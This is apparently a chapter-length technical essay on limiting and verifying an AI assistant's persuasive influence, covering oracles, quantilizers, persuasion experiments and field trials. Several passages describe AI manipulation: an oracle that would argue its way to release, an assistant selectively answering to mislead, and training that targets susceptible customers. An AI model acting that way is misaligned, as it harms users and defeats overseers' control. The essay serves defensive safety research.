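The savings provider can't be sure how firmly customers hold their first opinions, how much weight they give the assistant, or how far one message can move them. But it decides what the assistant may send. An assistant with only a few possible outputs has few ways to manipulate anyone, and a verifier can check the restriction without a human model.

Bits measure how much freedom a restriction leaves the system. With $k$ bits, it can choose among $2^k$ outputs, so one bit allows a choice between two. The table lists the restrictions from strictest to loosest, but the order can change with the details, since a long list can leave more freedom than a short template.

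| Restriction | What the savings assistant could still do | Choice left |
|---|---|---|
| Formal problems only | Say which fund costs less over five years at the listed fees | 1 bit, if only one answer is right |
| A short fixed list | Show one of eight pages that the provider has written | 3 bits |
| Bounded length or information | Reply with a number of up to three digits | About 10 bits |
| Fixed templates | Fill in a standard letter with ten blanks and eight permitted entries for each | 30 bits |
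| Banned kinds of content | Write anything except, for example, claims about what other savers chose | Hundreds of bits |

The last row leaves so much freedom because a 300-word reply with just two acceptable options for each word still allows 300 bits of choice. Only experiments on people can show whether a ban on manipulative wording makes a text less influential.

### Oracles with short answers

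In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study oracles, AI systems that can affect the world only by answering questions. An oracle could still use its answers to talk its operators into giving it more control. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case instead of modeling how this would happen. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible output would lead to its release, and that release brings it the highest possible reward. An oracle that can write anything will then choose such an output.

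A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its operators have good reason to think are safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones, but that estimate would depend on assumptions about how messages affect people.

The operators must also reward the oracle for each answer separately. Otherwise, it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second, but the two halves together form a 10-bit message that nobody has judged safe. Armstrong and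 O'Rourke accept this arrangement only if the operators can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

Giving a short answer can also make it true. If the savings provider asks which fund most customers will choose next month and publishes the answer, "fund A" may be correct only because customers read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle replies. The worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

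### Answers scored only when nobody reads them

Their second design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for self-fulfilling answers and puts no limit on length. It works in three steps.

1. The oracle predicts some quantity $F$, such as the share of customers who will choose fund A. Call its prediction $o$.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" $E$ occurs and nobody ever sees the prediction. An automatic system waits for the true value of $F$ and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
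3. If no erasure occurs, the system switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the prediction.

With a squared-error score, the reward is

$$R=-I_E\,(F-o)^2,$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is highest when $o=\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, the average value of $F$ when nobody reads the prediction. In those cases the prediction can't influence readers, so the oracle gains nothing by choosing one that would.

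Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. If the network had been scored on published predictions, its best prediction for this company would have been 10.5, because $0.7\times6+0.6\times10.5=10.5$. That prediction would have been accurate only because publishing it raised the profit by 4.5. The counterfactual network learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones.

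This design, like the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues, removes an incentive without limiting an effect. The published prediction of 6 still raised the profit to 7.8. Similarly, an honest forecast of how many savers will choose fund A could still sway its readers.

The design also works only for some questions. Someone has to specify $F$ precisely enough for an automatic system to score it, and that system must be safe from manipulation. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, people have to try the treatment in the erasure cases too. They also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Advice on a saver's particular situation rarely meets these conditions.

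*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model, so its operators don't have to withhold any real answers. It also notes that a forecast that comes true may be a bad result, because people who ask about future risks hope to prevent them and so want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them.

### Proving that there is only one answer

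Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have proposed another way to reduce an AI system's choice to one bit, even when the answer is long. The system must supply a solution and prove that it is the only correct one. It can then only give that solution or decline, so it cannot encode a hidden message by choosing among several correct solutions.

A request for the prime factors of 91 in ascending order has only one right answer, 7 and 13. If the order were free, there would be two right answers, and the system would have another bit to use. The system also has to send its proofs to a checking program, not a person, because the same fact can have many proofs. A free choice among 16 moments at which to reply adds four more bits.

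When a problem has several good solutions, the verifier can cap how much choice the system has instead of removing it. But there are countless correct ways to explain fund A's fees clearly, and nobody has a formal definition of "clear" to use in a proof.

An assistant that is free to decline questions can mislead people by choosing which ones to answer. Suppose the savings assistant compares costs whenever fund A is cheaper and declines whenever fund B is. Every answer it gives is provably correct, but it is selecting which true facts people see, as the truthful bot did in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. The provider can largely prevent this by having ordinary software make the comparison whenever the assistant declines.

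### Limiting how much a system may favour an output

A more flexible restriction lets the assistant write at length but ties it to a reference source, such as a group of human advisers whose record the provider knows. Let $\gamma(o)$ be the probability that the source would give output $o$ in a particular situation, and $\pi(o)$ the probability that the assistant gives it. The rule is that the assistant may favour any output by a factor of at most $2^k$:

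$$\pi(o)\le 2^k\,\gamma(o)\quad\text{for every } o.$$

Let $r(o)$ be the unknown probability that output $o$ harms the reader. Multiplying both sides by $r(o)$ and adding up over all outputs gives

$$\Pr_{\pi}(\text{harm})=\sum_o \pi(o)\,r(o)\;\le\;2^k\sum_o\gamma(o)\,r(o)=2^k\,\Pr_{\gamma}(\text{harm}).$$

The assistant's harm rate is therefore at most $2^k$ times that of the source. Only $r(o)$ depends on human psychology, and the proof holds whatever its values are, so it applies whether a text harms people by deceiving them, frightening them or changing what they want.

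This is the main result behind quantilizers, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. A quantilizer ranks the source's possible actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction. If it picks from the top 10%, its expected harm is at most 10 times the source's, and for the top 1%, at most 100 times. The provider could build something similar by having the source write 1,024 drafts and letting the assistant choose one. No text can then be more than 1,024 times as likely as it is from the source, so $k$ is 10.

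The bound is also the best possible without knowledge of $r(o)$. If the assistant favoured one output by more than a factor of $2^k$, that output might be the only harmful one, and the assistant's harm rate would exceed the bound. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) uses this argument against a common alternative, giving a system a bonus for actions that the source often takes. A system that maximises its goal plus this bonus tends to choose a single action, and nothing limits how harmful that action is.

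### What the bound is worth

If a source harms one reader in a million and $k$ is 10, the bound is $1{,}024\times0.000001$, or about 0.1% per answer. Over 1,000 answers, these bounds add up to 1.02, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. If the source's rate of harm is one in a million after every possible conversation history, the provider can multiply the chances of avoiding harm instead of adding the bounds, but the bound on the chance of any harm over the 1,000 answers is still 0.64.

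The problem is worse if the rate holds only for single messages. Suppose the assistant sends a customer 20 messages and chooses between two equally common versions of each, which is one bit per message. This gives 1,048,576 possible sequences. If exactly one is harmful, perhaps because the early messages build the trust that a later one exploits, the source produces it less than once in a million conversations, but the assistant can produce it every time. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they have to choose repeatedly.

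The provider also has to establish the source's harm rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it has to check about 3 million of the source's answers and find that none caused harm, which requires a reliable way to detect harm. A source that people consider ordinary or sensible may not be that safe. Human advisers can't write 1,024 drafts for every customer, so the source would probably be a language model that imitates them. The model's rare outputs may differ from theirs, so the provider has to measure the model's own harm rate.

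An average rate can hide harm to vulnerable users here too. Suppose all the harm falls on the 0.07% of users who OpenAI estimates show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A source that harms one user in a million overall then harms one in 700 of this group. Multiplying that rate by 1,024 gives a number above 1, so the bound offers these users no protection.

The bound also doesn't help against influence that is common in the source. If advisers use the sentence about what most savers chose in one conversation out of 50, an assistant with a $k$ of 6 can use it in every conversation, because $2^6=64$, which is more than 50. The bound is useful against rare disasters, but much everyday persuasion consists of things salespeople say all the time.

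Carey adds that the provider has to measure the source's harms separately, without subtracting its benefits. Suppose half of the source's recommendations bring customers an unrecorded gain of £100 and the other half an unrecorded loss of £100. The source does no damage on average, but an assistant that picks the half with the best sales might pick exactly the losses, and cost each customer £100. Where hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, Carey finds that only exact imitation of the source gives any guarantee. Even where quantilizing is safe, it beats imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than the average one. He concluded in 2019 that it was still unclear whether important tasks are like this.

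A limit on favouring is nearly the same as a limit on information. A system that chooses freely from a list of $2^k$ messages can make each one at most $2^k$ times as likely as a random pick from that list would. A yes-or-no oracle is therefore at most twice as likely to do harm as a coin toss. That bound gives little protection for a question such as "Is this bridge strong enough?", where answering by coin toss is already very dangerous.

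Even a few bits can have a large influence. A customer who trusts the assistant completely and asks which fund to choose may go from 0.50 to 0.90 on hearing the single letter "A". Customers can also keep asking, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of a million possible messages.

### How much present use would survive

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a sample of conversations and found that practical guidance accounts for 28.3% of messages, writing for 28.1% and information-seeking for 21.3%, together nearly 80%. No study sorts messages by how much freedom the reply needs, so the estimates below are rough and based only on matching topics to restrictions.

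| Restriction | Share of messages that might survive | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Formal problems only | At most 5% | Technical help, including programming, is about 5% |
| A short fixed list | Perhaps a few per cent | Most questions have too many possible answers to list |
| Bounded length or information | Up to 20% | Much information-seeking needs only a short reply |
| Fixed templates | Up to 40% | Information-seeking, plus practical guidance without tutoring |
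| Banned kinds of content | About 90% to 98% | Depends on how much personal conversation the ban covers |

The last row uses two different measures. The United Nations University article *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages and games and role-play at 0.4%, so banning both would leave about 98%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 11% of messages as "expressing", which usually means personal reflection, exploration or play, so banning them would leave 89%. The restriction that blocks the fewest messages therefore still allows almost everything else the assistant might do to influence people, including giving advice on money.

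The strictest restriction would harm some products much less than others. According to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, tasks from computer and mathematical occupations make up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. The share that could meet the restriction is at most that large, because most programming requests come without a formal specification and have many acceptable solutions. The ChatGPT figures probably understate technical use. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) notes that they exclude Codex, its coding agent, which is likely drawing technical work away from the chat product.

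Recent trends mean that most of the restrictions would rule out more of what people use AI for. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses of ChatGPT, but messages involving images and other media had grown to 7.8%, and a short list or a text template can't produce such media. On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19% between November 2025 and February 2026, so a fixed menu of a given length would cover less of what people want. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up.

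Shares of messages are also a poor measure of value. A customer whose partner has just died may send one message about what to do with the savings, and may need a long reply that takes the whole situation into account, which a template can't provide. Such a reply also leaves the most room for manipulation, because the assistant can adapt every sentence to one person.

### Where restriction works well

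A short program can check that a reply is on a list or below a certain length. The check needs no data about the customer, and its result is the same whether or not the customer is bereaved. The provider could use it today. It also avoids a danger of accurate human models, which is that someone could use them to search for the texts that influence people most.

This approach suits engineering and mathematics best, because the value of an answer in those fields doesn't depend on how people react to it. If an AI system proposes a controller for an electricity grid, the verifier can check that the voltage stays within limits. If it proposes a proof, a checking program accepts or rejects each step regardless of how persuasive the writing is. People still decide which problems to pose and whether to use the solutions, but the system has little opportunity to influence those decisions.

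Restriction can also help the savings provider, if it accepts a more limited product. If the assistant only chooses among eight fixed pages, the provider can test every page on people beforehand. Suppose the provider shows each page to 10,000 representative readers and finds that 1% of them end up in a fund that is wrong for them. Then even if the assistant always picks the page most likely to mislead each customer, at most about 8% of customers will end up in the wrong fund after seeing one page. This is the $2^k$ bound with $k=3$. The test requires 80,000 readers but no theory of persuasion. With two pages, the figure would be 2%.

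## Whether manipulative wording predicts changed minds

If the savings assistant writes its own replies instead of choosing among tested pages, the provider can ban the kinds of wording that people associate with manipulation, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A verifier can check replies against the ban, but a guarantee about customers also needs a linking claim, which states that every permitted output has a bounded effect on every person covered. If $P$ is the set of permitted outputs and $K^*$ is the true rule by which people respond, the claim is

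$$\Pr_{K^*}\left[\,D(h',b')>\varepsilon \mid h,o\,\right]\le\delta$$

for every output $o$ in $P$ and every state $h$ that a user in the class $C$ might be in. Here $h'$ is the user's state after reading the output, and $b'$ is the state they would have reached on the baseline.

The claim linking manipulative wording to changed minds is itself a coarse human model. It implies that readers won't react strongly to permitted texts, though it doesn't predict which fund a reader will choose. Researchers can test it by checking whether people change their minds less when a system uses less manipulative wording.

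### Counting cues and changes of mind

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a test with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in total and covered every combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either talked to the model for at least five exchanges or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they rated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or investing part of a bonus payment.

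The model had a hidden goal in both conversation groups. For one group, its instructions told it to pursue the goal with manipulative cues. For the other, they gave only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Another language model then checked the replies on public policy for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group
- raising doubts about the people or institutions around the user
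- raising doubts about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The savings assistant's sentence about what most people of the user's age chose might count as pressure to conform, even if it is true.

Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% otherwise. The next table shows how often people's opinions moved in the intended direction. "Switched" covers people who started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least half of the remaining distance.

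| Subject and outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Public policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance, switched | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health, switched | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |

On public policy, the two conversation groups didn't differ significantly in their opinions, petition signing or donations, although one saw more than three times as many cues. The extra cues may still have had an effect, because the 95% interval for the difference in switching, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 3 percentage points lower to 10 points higher. The upper end is twice the savings assistant's limit.

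The comparison with the cards is stronger evidence that something other than cues was changing minds. If each conversation had five replies and cues occurred independently, about 84% of conversations in the first group would contain a cue, compared with 37% in the second. If cues were the only reason that conversations had more effect than the cards, the first group's advantage over the cards should be more than twice the second's. But for switching, the advantages were 18 and 14 points.

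When told to manipulate, the model strengthened beliefs significantly more often in finance and did better on both measures of belief in health. Without that instruction, it strengthened health beliefs less often than the cards did, perhaps because the health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive. Telling the model to manipulate made no significant difference to what people did in any subject. Whether cues explain the exceptions is also unclear, because Akbulut and colleagues validated their scoring only for public policy and didn't count cues in the other subjects.

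Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US were more alike, with no significant difference in 7 of the 12 comparisons in the appendix. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on health and public policy, but their beliefs strengthened less often. Because these tests pool the card readers with the people who talked to the model, they show that responses generally differ between countries, but not whether the model's effect does.

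People were less likely to move towards the model's view if the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it maligned an out-group or raised doubts about the people and institutions around them. The researchers didn't correct these correlations for the number of tests, and they didn't assign the cues at random. If the model used fear mainly on people who were already resisting, fear would seem to backfire even if it worked.

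Errors in the cue counts may also have hidden a real relationship. The scoring model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set weighted towards difficult cases. A ban on manipulative cues is therefore harder to check than a ban on replies over a certain length.

### Factual claims as a predictor

For political opinions, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicts persuasion much better than manipulative wording does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's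 own values, persuaded people less than that basic instruction did. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers also made some of the AI models give shorter, slower replies, of about 55 words after about 92 seconds instead of 294 words almost at once. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points.

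This experimental result supports limits on length or speed, although the study changed both together and can't show which mattered. The slower models still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, about as much as debaters who had practised against the AI. The effect of the unrestricted models also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, so a linking claim has to specify when the provider measures the shift.

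### Bans on false or emotional content

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the most persuasive models and prompts tended to produce less accurate claims. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points but it became no more persuasive.

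Readers were also poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims barely correlated with people's sense that their partner had lied ($r = 0.05$). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

A ban on false claims would protect people from some false beliefs, but it might not make an assistant much less persuasive. When told to use information, that version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation. If the provider removed every false one, about 15 would remain, more than the model made in total under other prompts. The assistant could also mislead people by selecting among true facts, as Chandra and colleagues' truthful bot did.

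A ban on emotional appeals might remove some of the weaker ways to change political opinions and leave the strongest in place. But changing opinions is different from getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. Of eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others, including emotional appeals.

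Across the 15 conditions in the first study, the effect on support had almost no correlation with the effect on signing ($r = 0.05$). With so few conditions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Even so, the savings provider shouldn't assume that a text with little effect on customers' opinions of fund A also has little effect on how many of them choose the fund.

None of these experiments measures the effects of manipulation and honest argument separately. Someone who changes their mind after reading 25 claims may have weighed them carefully, or may have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The data of Hackenburg and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations. A weak link between cues and changed opinions also doesn't show that cues are harmless, because cues may change some minds by bypassing people's reasoning while good arguments change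 others.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers often have to wait years for the outcome they care about, so they measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Relying on a surrogate can be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and gave them either one of the drugs or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

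In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a surrogate can stand in for the real outcome. If $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome, the most demanding condition is

$$\Pr(Y \mid S, Z)=\Pr(Y \mid S).$$

This means that once researchers know the surrogate, knowing which treatment someone received doesn't help them predict the outcome. The table applies this condition and the simpler ones to manipulative cues. The treatment is the instruction to manipulate, except in the last row, where the treatment is talking to the model instead of reading the cards.

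| Condition | Evidence for manipulative cues |
|---|---|
| The treatment changes the surrogate | Met on public policy, where the cue rate rose from 8.8% to 30.3% |
| The treatment changes the outcome | Not shown on public policy; shown for three of eight outcomes in finance and health, where nobody counted cues |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | Some cues go with more change and others with less |
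| The surrogate accounts for the whole effect | Probably not, since conversations with few cues still changed many more minds than the cards did |

The number of factual claims comes closer to meeting the last condition. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for it, the AI models' advantage over human persuaders was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although one interval still reached 3 points. But the number of claims is a surrogate only for changes in opinion, since the information strategy was the worst at getting people to sign petitions. A limit on factual claims would also stop the savings assistant from explaining fees.

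Even a surrogate that met all of Prentice's conditions wouldn't establish the linking claim, because those conditions are about probabilities across a population, whereas the linking claim covers every permitted text and every user.

A treatment can improve a surrogate that usually goes with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The heart drugs suppressed extra beats but also seem to have caused fatal rhythms in some patients.

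A ban on cues could fail in a similar way. Suppose the savings assistant uses fear in 30% of conversations, which raises the chance of choosing fund A by 0.02 each time. It also makes ten factual claims per conversation, each of which raises the chance by 0.003. The average rise is 0.036, within the limit of 0.05. The provider bans fear but keeps training the assistant to increase sales, and it learns to make 20 claims per conversation. The cue rate falls to zero, but the average rise is now 0.06, which exceeds the limit.

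The paradox can also arise if the ban changes who receives the cues. Suppose frightening messages sway 50 of 1,000 customers and have no effect on the rest. Before the ban, the assistant sends them to 300 customers chosen at random, including about 15 of the 50. After the ban, it sends them to only 50 customers, but training has led it to target exactly the 50 who respond. Frightening messages have fallen by five-sixths, but the number of customers they sway has more than tripled.

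### What proxies are good for

A ban on manipulative cues can be worthwhile even if those cues predict changed minds poorly. Akbulut and colleagues count the manipulative process itself as harmful, whether or not it succeeds. A provider can forbid its assistant to frighten customers for the same reason it would forbid its staff to do so. It then needs to show only that such attempts are rare, without having to show that they predict changed minds.

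Manipulation attempts are also easier to test before release, because no real person has to be exposed to them. DarkBench tests models for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tactics for keeping users engaged. PersuSafety tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. Neither benchmark can measure whether a real person would have changed their mind.

Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini discuss public policy with language models that played participants with different levels of knowledge and resistance. Cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when Gemini was told to use them, 22.3% when it was given only the goal, and 1.9% when it was told only to help the participant decide. The first two rates are more than twice those in conversations with people. The researchers suggest that simulated participants behave differently from real ones, so a provider shouldn't use such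 rates to predict how many cues its customers will see. But the instructions ranked in the same order by cue rate with simulated and real participants, so simulations may still help a provider compare versions of its assistant.

Several proxies together may predict changed minds better than any one of them. A single count of all eight cues mixes those associated with more change and those associated with less. The provider could score each cue separately and also measure the number of claims, their accuracy and the length of replies. It would need data about people to weight these measures, making the combined score a learned human model. The differences between subjects, countries, opinions and actions suggest that weights fitted in one setting may not work in another.

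Identifying manipulative tactics can also help users directly. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden aim. After the agent's third reply, some participants saw a warning and labels on its manipulative messages. They could open a message to see the tactic highlighted and read about the hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the agent's aim than those of participants who talked to the same agent without the labels.

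This 78% reduction is large, but it is an average. If every savings customer's shift fell by 78%, a shift of 0.20 would become 0.044, which is within the limit, but a shift of 0.30 would become 0.066, which is above it. The study also can't separate the effect of naming tactics from that of revealing the hidden aim. Since both groups talked to a manipulative agent, it is unknown whether such labels would make people reject good advice.

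The labels were also easier to produce in the experiment than they would be in practice. Smith and colleagues had the agent choose its tactic before writing each reply and took the labels from that plan. They had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two of the researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. If the savings assistant had learned to manipulate customers through training, the provider might have no plan to read.

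## Measuring influence in the field instead of modelling it

The provider can measure the assistant's influence directly, without predicting it from the assistant's wording, by randomly giving some customers the assistant and others the neutral page, then comparing which funds they pick. This needs no human model $K$ and no linking claim, because the difference between the two groups includes the assistant's average effect however it changes people's minds. The trial gives a statistical bound on the assistant's influence on the participants. The provider then has to argue that the bound will hold for later customers.

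### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a company's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in a population by changing its algorithm:

$$P=\sup_{f\in F}\;\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{dist}\bigl(z(u),z_f(u)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $U$ is the set of people and $F$ is the set of changes the company could make. $z(u)$ is some fact about person $u$ under the present algorithm, such as their chance of choosing fund A, and $z_f(u)$ is the same fact after change $f$. If the company has a friendly setting that would move the average customer by 0.03 and a pushy one that would move them by 0.08, its performative power is at least 0.08, even if it never uses the pushy setting.

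Testing one setting gives only a lower bound on performative power, because an untested setting may do more. A lower bound is useful to a competition authority that wants to show how powerful a company is, but a verifier needs an upper bound. A trial can also understate the effect of the setting it tests, because rises and falls both add to the average distance but cancel out when the provider compares the groups.

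Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power gains little more from steering people than from predicting their behaviour. Low power would therefore weaken a recommender's incentive to change its users, which Krueger and colleagues studied. In Hardt and colleagues' market model, personalisation increases a company's power, while competition between two identical services can reduce it to zero. But people in that model respond rationally to the algorithm, so competition may do less to limit influence that bypasses people's reasoning.

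### Measuring it for online search

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The case raised the question of how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging a page. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this without Google's cooperation by building a browser extension. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for people to notice.

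Over five months, 85 participants produced 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google. The top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place, a loss of 44%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, the combination of boxes, advertisements and a drop of one place reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

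The researchers didn't need to know whether people trusted Google's ranking or just clicked on whatever came first. They also got precise results from few people, because each participant supplied over 500 clicks on average. This assumes that rearranging one page doesn't affect how someone behaves on the next. A saver may choose a fund only once, and a conversation that has changed their mind also affects their later choices, so the savings provider needs thousands of customers instead of 85.

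### Experiments on social media feeds

Clicks don't show what people believe afterwards. Researchers who study feeds have therefore combined random changes with surveys.

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran several such experiments. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the share of posts from sources with the user's political leaning from about 54% to 36%. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People spent much less time on the platforms but became no less polarised, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds didn't measurably change polarisation either.

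Later experiments on X did find effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension and a language model to find posts expressing hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. After a week, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

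In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm as X designed it. In 2023 they paid users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, so some participants first switched the algorithm on during the study, and others switched it off.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | People | Effect on attitudes |
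|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | 23,377 | None measurable on eight measures |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% less exposure to hostile posts | 1 week | 727 | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 23% more exposure to hostile posts | 1 week | 529 | 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8) |
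| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 1,206 | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and news (0.04 to 0.21) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | 3,759 | None significant |

### Why the results differ

Duration can't be the main reason why the results differ, since the longest experiment in the table found no effect and the shortest found one. What the researchers changed probably matters more. Nyhan and colleagues moved all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feed, but political content made up only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts they expected to be most divisive, which made up about a tenth of their participants' feeds.

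The outcomes also differ. X's algorithm changed people's views on policy, on the investigations into Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine, but not their hostility to the other party. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings alone, and these changed only in response to an intervention aimed at hostility.

Another explanation, from Gauthier and colleagues, is that the algorithm's effect persists after it is switched off. Among users new to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who follow such accounts still see their posts after returning to a chronological feed. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could therefore find no effect, even if the algorithm had changed everyone's views years before. However, Gauthier and colleagues didn't switch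 the new users back. They inferred persistence from people who were already using the algorithm, who may differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment ended, which is too soon to tell whether the change lasted.

The null results are also only partly reassuring, because they don't rule out small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, the size of the effect that Gauthier and colleagues found on X. For an option that people choose half the time, one standard deviation is 0.5, so an effect of 0.12 standard deviations is a shift of 0.06 in the probability of choosing it. A trial of the savings assistant with that precision could therefore find "no measurable effect" even if the true shift was above the limit of 0.05.

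### A guarantee that runs while people use the system

Suppose the provider wants to detect a rise from 0.50 to 0.52 in the chance of choosing fund A. A limit of 0.05 might seem to make this unnecessary, but one conversation can add to the next. With equal groups, a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, each group needs

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.52\times0.48)}{0.02^2}\approx 9{,}800$$

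customers, or about 19,600 in total. If only one customer in 20 reads the page, the total rises to about 103,000.

This calculation allows the provider to look at the results once. If it checks ten times at even intervals and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19%. A sequential test avoids this problem. The provider pairs each customer who used the assistant with one from the held-out group, who read the page, and ignores pairs who chose the same fund. It then keeps a score that starts at 1:

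- If only the assistant's user chose fund A, it multiplies the score by 1.04.
- If only the page's reader did, it multiplies the score by 0.96.

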